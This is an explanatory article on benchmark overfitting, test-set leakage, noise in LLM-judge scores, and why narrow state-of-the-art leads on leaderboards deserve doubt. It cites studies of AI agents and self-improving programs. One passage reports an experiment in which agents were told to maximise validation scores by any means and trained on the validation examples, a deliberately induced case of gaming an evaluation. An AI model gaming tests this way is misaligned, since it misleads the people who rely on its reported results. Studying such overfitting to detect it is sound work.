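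Another explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. If two models give the same answers, testing both reveals no more about the test set than testing one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers make similar predictions, and that this lets test sets be reused more times before they become unreliable, both in theory and in experiments. Two models that agree on 85% of images can still differ by up to 15 percentage points in accuracy.

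### Short descriptions

A further explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. Researchers may look at hundreds of scores but often keep only a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. A short description cannot contain much information about the chance features of a test set. If there are M possible descriptions, the bound for fixed models applies with k = M, no matter how the researchers used test scores to choose among them.

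In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea with AI agents running on Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent made up to several hundred attempts to improve a model and saw a validation score after each one. A second agent summarized the explorer's method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A "reproducer" then had to build the model from only this summary and the training data, without the explorer's code or the validation set.

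The experiments used eight datasets, including census records, gene measurements, photographs and text. Reproducers given a summary matched or beat the explorers at 38 of the 41 points where an explorer had improved on its own best result. Without a summary, they only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In one case, the explorer had made about 30 changes to a small language model. A 16-token summary preserved the model's performance, but an 8-token summary did not.

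Bertran and colleagues also restricted the explorer's feedback to a single bit, which indicated whether each new model had set a record score. The explorers did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. In 50 attempts, about 14 million different sequences of feedback can lead to the seventh record. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound for fixed models then limits the error to 4.7 points, and a sharper version for classification limits it to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the stage of the search. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

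To check that reproduction from summaries would fail when there was overfitting, they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. Many agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries failed to match any of these 38. They also failed to match six of the other 64, so the check gives some false alarms.

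This is good evidence that agents' large gains come from methods that work on new data, but the experiment could easily miss small amounts of overfitting. A reproducer counted as successful if its result was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's. For an explorer with 80% accuracy, that means 76% or above, and most new records beat the previous one by less than those four points. The deliberate overfitting was also much cruder than the kind that builds up as a researcher slowly adapts to scores. The mathematical guarantee for the summaries is weak too. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, it only limits the error to about 20 points.

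### False steps in self-improving agents

A self-improving agent proposes changes to its own program, or to one it is developing, tests them on a benchmark and keeps those that seem to help. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how many of the accepted changes were real improvements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program for identifying one type of forest cover. Every round used the same evaluation set. Sun and colleagues then checked each accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples and called it false if it brought no improvement.

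The table shows results from 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples. The "Elite" rule is inspired by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves a population of programs.

| Rule for accepting changes | Changes accepted per run | Share that were false | Final true improvement | Overstatement of final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.7 points | 0.47 points |
| Best of eight, if better than the current program | 13.0 | 19% | 7.0 points | 0.43 points |
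| Significance test at 0.05 for each change | 6.4 | 2% | 6.5 points | 0.31 points |
| Significance test with Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0% | 2.4 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.0 points | 0.05 points |

REUSE, the new method, tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. The agent's next proposals can then depend on the evaluation set only through the sequence of earlier decisions. REUSE corrects for every sequence that could have occurred. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p such sequences, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p successful rounds. Each candidate gets an error allowance of

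δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

These allowances add up to at most α over the whole search, so with α = 0.05 there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is real. This makes the test very strict in later rounds. Suppose one change has succeeded by round 10, and a candidate disagrees with the current program on 10% of 2,000 examples. The candidate needs a true advantage of about 4 points for REUSE to detect it reliably, whereas a measured lead of 1.4 points would be significant in a single planned test. REUSE still does well because it is much more lenient in the first few rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find, while the Bonferroni rule spreads its allowance evenly over all 1,600 possible tests.

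Most of the false changes seem to come from choosing the best of several candidates and testing many times, and adaptive dependence was probably not the main cause. The Bonferroni rule does not correct for adaptive dependence, yet it accepted no false changes. This held even with 10,000 examples, when it accepted 6.5 changes per run and reached a true improvement of 6.9 points. The experiment covers a single task, so the 20.7% is not an estimate for self-improving agents in general.

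The results of Sun and colleagues are compatible with those of Bertran and colleagues, because one experiment measured how many steps were false and the other measured the outcome of a search. Under the best-of-eight rule, about one accepted change in five was false, but the final program was truly 7 points better, and the evaluation set overstated this gain by less than half a point. The average accepted change improved accuracy by about 0.5 points, which is as large as the standard error of the difference between two programs that disagree on 5% of 2,000 examples. Many individual steps were therefore too small to distinguish from chance. A reproducer with a 5% tolerance would not notice if a few of them were useless.

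### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score can also be too high because the training data contained the test questions or their answers, which is called **leakage** or contamination. Leakage can inflate a model's first score, whereas adaptive overfitting requires feedback from earlier scores. Allouah and Duchi point out that keeping the questions secret prevents leakage but not adaptive overfitting. The Ladder and REUSE control what people or agents can learn from scores, so they don't help if a model has already memorized the answers.

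Leakage is a particular concern for language models because they train on so much text from the internet. It could also affect the experiments with short summaries, since an agent that remembers a public validation set doesn't need to learn about it from scores. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did worse with very short summaries. They also made agents train models from scratch on tasks such as ImageNet, where an existing model might have seen the validation images. But they acknowledge that only data collected after the language model's training would settle the question.

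The studies of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle are reassuring about adaptive overfitting, but they mostly concern models trained on a designated training set. They do not show that language models would keep the same ranking on a new test. If one model has memorized the old questions and another has not, new questions could reverse their order even if nobody used a test score to choose a model.

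## The case for doubting a marginal state-of-the-art gain

Rankings of image classifiers and Kaggle entries have mostly survived new test data, but that says little about a single record with a narrow lead. The argument for doubting such a record has three premises:

1. The lead is about as large as the random variation in the comparison.
2. The authors picked the winning result from several attempts.
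3. Only records are rewarded, so lucky results reach readers more often than unlucky ones.

If all three hold, the reported gain is probably too large, and there may be no gain at all. Showing that a gain is exaggerated takes less evidence than showing that it is absent, because picking high scores exaggerates real gains too. Suppose a new model is truly 0.7 points better and the test has 2,000 questions, as in the 1.4-point example. Among statistically significant comparisons, its lead will average about 1.8 points. The probability that there is any gain also depends on how often new methods are really better.

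### How leads compare with noise

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), which examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. The programs in these papers either classified images or segmented them, which means outlining structures in them. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median lead for both tasks was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

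Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the method ranked second in each paper was actually better than the one ranked first. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The papers did not report how closely the models' results matched, so the team estimated this from other datasets. The conclusions held when they assumed a closer or looser match.

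The 86% is not the share of claims that are false. A lead of 0.01 on 500 images is five images. If the models disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, and there is about a 24% chance that the order is wrong, so the new method is still probably better. With 4,000 images, that chance would fall to about 2%, and the team also found in simulations that test sets need to be at least eight times the usual size. These figures assume that each paper reports the only result its authors tried, so they understate the chance of a wrong order when authors tried several.

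*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between training seeds to this calculation and reports much higher probabilities of a false claim. Some of the increase may come from counting luck on individual test items twice.

Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge have a further source of noise. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, splits the error variance of a model's average score roughly as follows:

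error variance = A/questions + B/judges + C/(questions × judges).

A measures how much models differ in which questions suit them, B measures how much judges differ in which models they favour, and C covers everything else. The number of questions does not appear in the B term, so adding questions to a benchmark with one judge can improve its precision only up to a limit.

Anand had nine judges score 14 language models, each with three prompt configurations, on a scale from 0 to 5. The smallest difference the benchmarks could detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers. Their median was 0.28 points, and all 17 of those on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, were too small for that benchmark to detect.

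This comparison may be too harsh. One of the nine judges was deliberately weak, and Anand found that MT-Bench's own grading template separated models better than the common rubric used in the main experiment. Judges also agreed much more when they compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one. But they then favoured the answer they saw first, so a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Of 53 published gains in win rate, 70% were too small to detect.

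The choice of test settings also matters. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared 12 language models under many configurations. On average, about 96% of the gap between neighbouring models rested on questions whose result changed with the configuration. The standard for a stable result is strict, because a question counts as changeable even if a model gets it right under every configuration except one. By this standard, an average of 85% of a model's correct answers were also changeable.

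### Selection and rewards

Papers seldom report how many attempts their authors made. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four reported whether the evaluation was run more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any kind of uncertainty.

A search does not always make the result unreliable. Mayo (2025), a philosopher of statistics, warns in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* that a small p-value is misleading if researchers report only the cases in which method A beats method B. But Mayo also points out that when police search a whole database for a DNA match, this data dredging makes their conclusion more reliable. A search is harmful when it makes a false conclusion easy to reach. Choosing among 20 variants by validation scores therefore counts as only one attempt here.

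At the conference where Mayo gave this talk, the philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that leaderboards let algorithms look better than they are. The computer scientist Ben Recht replied that the theory predicts this but he does not see it in practice. Mayo is "not yet convinced" that climbing a leaderboard resembles p-hacking. The Kaggle results support Recht, except on differences as small as the typical gap between a new record and the previous one.

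The claim that only records are rewarded is too strong. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) searched the abstracts of papers accepted by six major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share that mentioned the state of the art ranged from 20% to 53% across conferences and years, so most of these papers did not advertise a record in those words. The count misses phrases such as "best performance" and includes papers that mention the state of the art without claiming to beat it. It also covers only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether claiming a record helps a paper get accepted. The MICCAI figures suggest that in some fields nearly everyone who introduces a method claims that it outperforms the others.

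### The combined probability

Suppose that 30% of new methods are really better than the old one, and that a real gain has an 80% chance of producing a significant win. Let f be the chance that a method with no real gain produces one anyway. The probability that a significant win is real is then

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × f).

With one attempt, f is 2.5%, as for a single variant in the earlier example, and the probability that the win is real is 93%. If any of 20 equivalent attempts could have produced the win, f rises to 40% and the probability falls to 46%. The table shows how much these probabilities depend on the assumed share of methods that are better.

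| Share of methods really better | One attempt | Five attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 43% | 18% |
| 30% | 93% | 74% | 46% |
| 60% | 98% | 91% | 75% |

The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true share. The calculation also simplifies in ways that matter:

- It gives real gains only one chance to show. If they had 20 independent chances too, they would almost always produce a significant win, and the 46% would become 52%.
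- It treats the 20 attempts as independent. Using the correlations of 0.5 and 0.75 from the example with 20 variants, the 46% becomes 62% or 73%.
- It assumes that the test is sensitive enough. A true lead of 0.7 points on 2,000 questions has only a 17% chance of being significant, and then a win is real with a probability of 74% even after one attempt.
- It counts every significant win equally, although a marginal win is weaker evidence than a clear one.

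Accounting for the p-value makes the largest difference. With a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, the probability that a win is real falls from 93% to 70% for a single attempt, and from 46% to about 15% for the best of 20. A marginal win after a long search can even be evidence against a gain, because the best of 20 useless variants falls in that range 6.5% of the time, while a single test of a real gain does so only 2.7% of the time.

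### Oh's study of ten leaderboards

Many state-of-the-art records are averages over several tasks, and a model can have the best average without being best at most of them. Oh took the top 20 models on each of ten leaderboards (14 on the forecasting ones) and compared every pair, about 1,700 of them. In each pair, the model with the better average counted as the winner and had to pass three checks. Let δ be the winner's lead on one task.

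- **Effect size** is the average of δ divided by its standard deviation across tasks. The winner fails if this is 0.2 or less.
- **Win rate** is the share of tasks on which δ is positive. The winner fails at 60% or less.
- **Breakdown point** is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the order of the averages. The winner fails at 20% or less.

Suppose a model's leads on five tasks are 8, −1, −1, −1 and −2 points. The model wins by 0.6 points on average, but the effect size is about 0.14, it wins only one of the five tasks, and removing that task reverses the result. Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails at least one of the three checks, and this model fails all of them.

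| Leaderboard | Tasks | Fail on effect size | Fail on win rate | Fail on breakdown point | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
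| TabArena, regression (data in tables) | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Across all the pairs, 52% are fragile. The last two rows cover the same models and datasets with different metrics. Squared error gives more weight to large mistakes, so one unusual dataset can dominate the average.

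The thresholds are fairly lenient, and even when the win-rate threshold is relaxed to 50%, between 35% and 75% of pairs remain fragile. On HELM MMLU, 53% of comparisons among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. The 53% figure is more relevant here because state-of-the-art claims compare models near the top.

However, differences between tasks are not sampling noise. If each of the five leads above came from a million questions, none of them would be in doubt, and the model would still fail every check. The HELM MMLU data contain similar cases. A standard test across the 57 subjects found a significant difference in 75% of pairs, so at least 14% of pairs were both significantly different and fragile. Oh acknowledges that the checks cannot distinguish weak evidence from a benchmark that mixes very different tasks.

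Oh also argues that adding tasks would not solve the problem, because the fragile share on HELM MMLU was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. But the three checks describe how a model's leads vary across tasks, and adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of that variation without reducing it. Adding tasks can still make it clearer which model has the better average.

The study is therefore good evidence that "state of the art" often implies more than an average can show. It is weaker evidence that the leads are due to chance, and it covers leaderboards, not the claims researchers made in papers.

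### The top of one current leaderboard

Arena prints an interval next to each score on its text leaderboard. In autumn 2026 the first four places were as follows.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
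| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |

Arena calculates a model's best possible rank as one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. By this rule, any of the first three models could be the best.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious test, and comparing the scores directly is more precise. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, Argon's 11-point lead over Muse Wonder has a standard error of about 4 (p = 0.006), and Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon has a standard error of 5.7 (p = 0.48). Both Google models are therefore significantly ahead of third place, but they do not differ significantly from each other. A 4-point lead would mean users prefer Carbon to Argon about 50.6% of the time.

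Arena's overview page of 22 November 2026 shows no intervals and describes Carbon as "7 points above rank 2". The intervals that Arena does print cover only chance in the votes and do not account for a company choosing the luckiest of several private variants before release.

### Objections

Someone choosing a model can reasonably go by the average score. If two models cost the same, the higher scorer is the better bet even when its lead is far from significant, and a wrong choice between nearly equal models does little harm. Oh accepts this but denies that it justifies claiming that one model is generally superior. Users with a particular job in mind may also need more than the average. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index of general capability, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164,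 but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

A stronger objection is that small real gains add up. Ten improvements of 0.3 points make 3 points if they combine fully. A test with 2,000 questions would usually detect that total, though it would miss nearly all the individual steps. A field that rejected every gain it could not confirm might stop improving. In experiments by Sun and colleagues with 10,000 evaluation examples, keeping the best of eight changes improved the program by 7.19 points on average, slightly more than the 6.9 points under the much stricter Bonferroni rule. This is a good reason to keep building on small gains, but not to count each one as a discovery. Researchers can check the total by comparing the latest model with a much older one.

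The assumption that some methods bring exactly no gain is also artificial, since two different models almost never have identical accuracy. Christodoulou and colleagues avoid it by asking which method is better. For the 1.4-point lead, the probability that the new model is better was about 98%, but that calculation treats leads of every size as equally likely before the results are seen.

That starting point is too generous for a mature benchmark, where large improvements are rare. Suppose true leads follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The shrinkage formula then gives an expected lead of just under 0.5 points and an 87% chance that the new model is better. Dropping the null hypothesis of zero difference makes it much more plausible that the gain is real, but most of the doubt about its size remains.

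Experienced readers may already discount small records, in which case the exaggeration would mislead few people. Oh replies that researchers have known about these problems for nearly two decades and still make the same claims. More fundamentally, readers don't know how much to discount. The best of 20 comparisons needs a much larger correction than a single planned one, and most papers don't say which they report. A reader who discounts every small gain equally will therefore discount planned comparisons too much and selected results too little.

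### Evidence that should remove the doubt

Five kinds of evidence answer different parts of the argument.

| Evidence | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison fixed in advance, including the model, baseline, datasets and metric | Choosing among results after seeing test scores | Chance, and a badly tuned baseline |
| Equal tuning for both methods | Crediting the method with gains that came from tuning | Chance, and selective reporting |
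| A paired interval for the lead that excludes differences too small to matter | Chance in the sources of variation that it covers | Selection, and a badly tuned baseline |
| Fresh test items, used once | Luck on the old items, adaptive overfitting and memorized answers | A badly tuned baseline |
| An independent rerun, reported whatever the result | Mistakes and selective reporting by the authors | Luck on the old items, if the rerun uses them again |

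Testing a model on new questions is especially informative when nobody knows how many attempts came before. If the authors freeze the model first, it is the only one tested, so the history of the search no longer matters. For the win that had a 46% probability of being real, a second significant win on new questions raises the probability to about 97%, and failing to win significantly lowers it to 15%.

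Some organizations already provide independent runs. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, warns that developers may report the scores that flatter their models, so it adds its own evaluations and results from independently run leaderboards, which appear regardless of the outcome. It also warns that developers can optimize models for particular benchmarks. Rerunning the same benchmark would not reveal this.

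How much of this evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) arranges claims in five steps:

1. The model obtained a stated score.
2. The method beats specified baselines under matched conditions.
3. The gain comes from the proposed idea.
4. The gain survives on independent tests and in relevant new conditions.
5. The method makes progress on the real problem.

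Each step needs new evidence, and a leaderboard usually supports at most the first two. The second step needs equal tuning and a paired interval, and the fourth needs fresh items. Authors with only a narrow lead in the average can write that their method "ranks first on this benchmark", as Oh suggests, and add its win rate and effect size.

For the smallest gains, wording the claim more carefully may be the only practical option. If two models disagree on 10% of questions and the true lead is 0.3 percentage points, a paired test would need about 87,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
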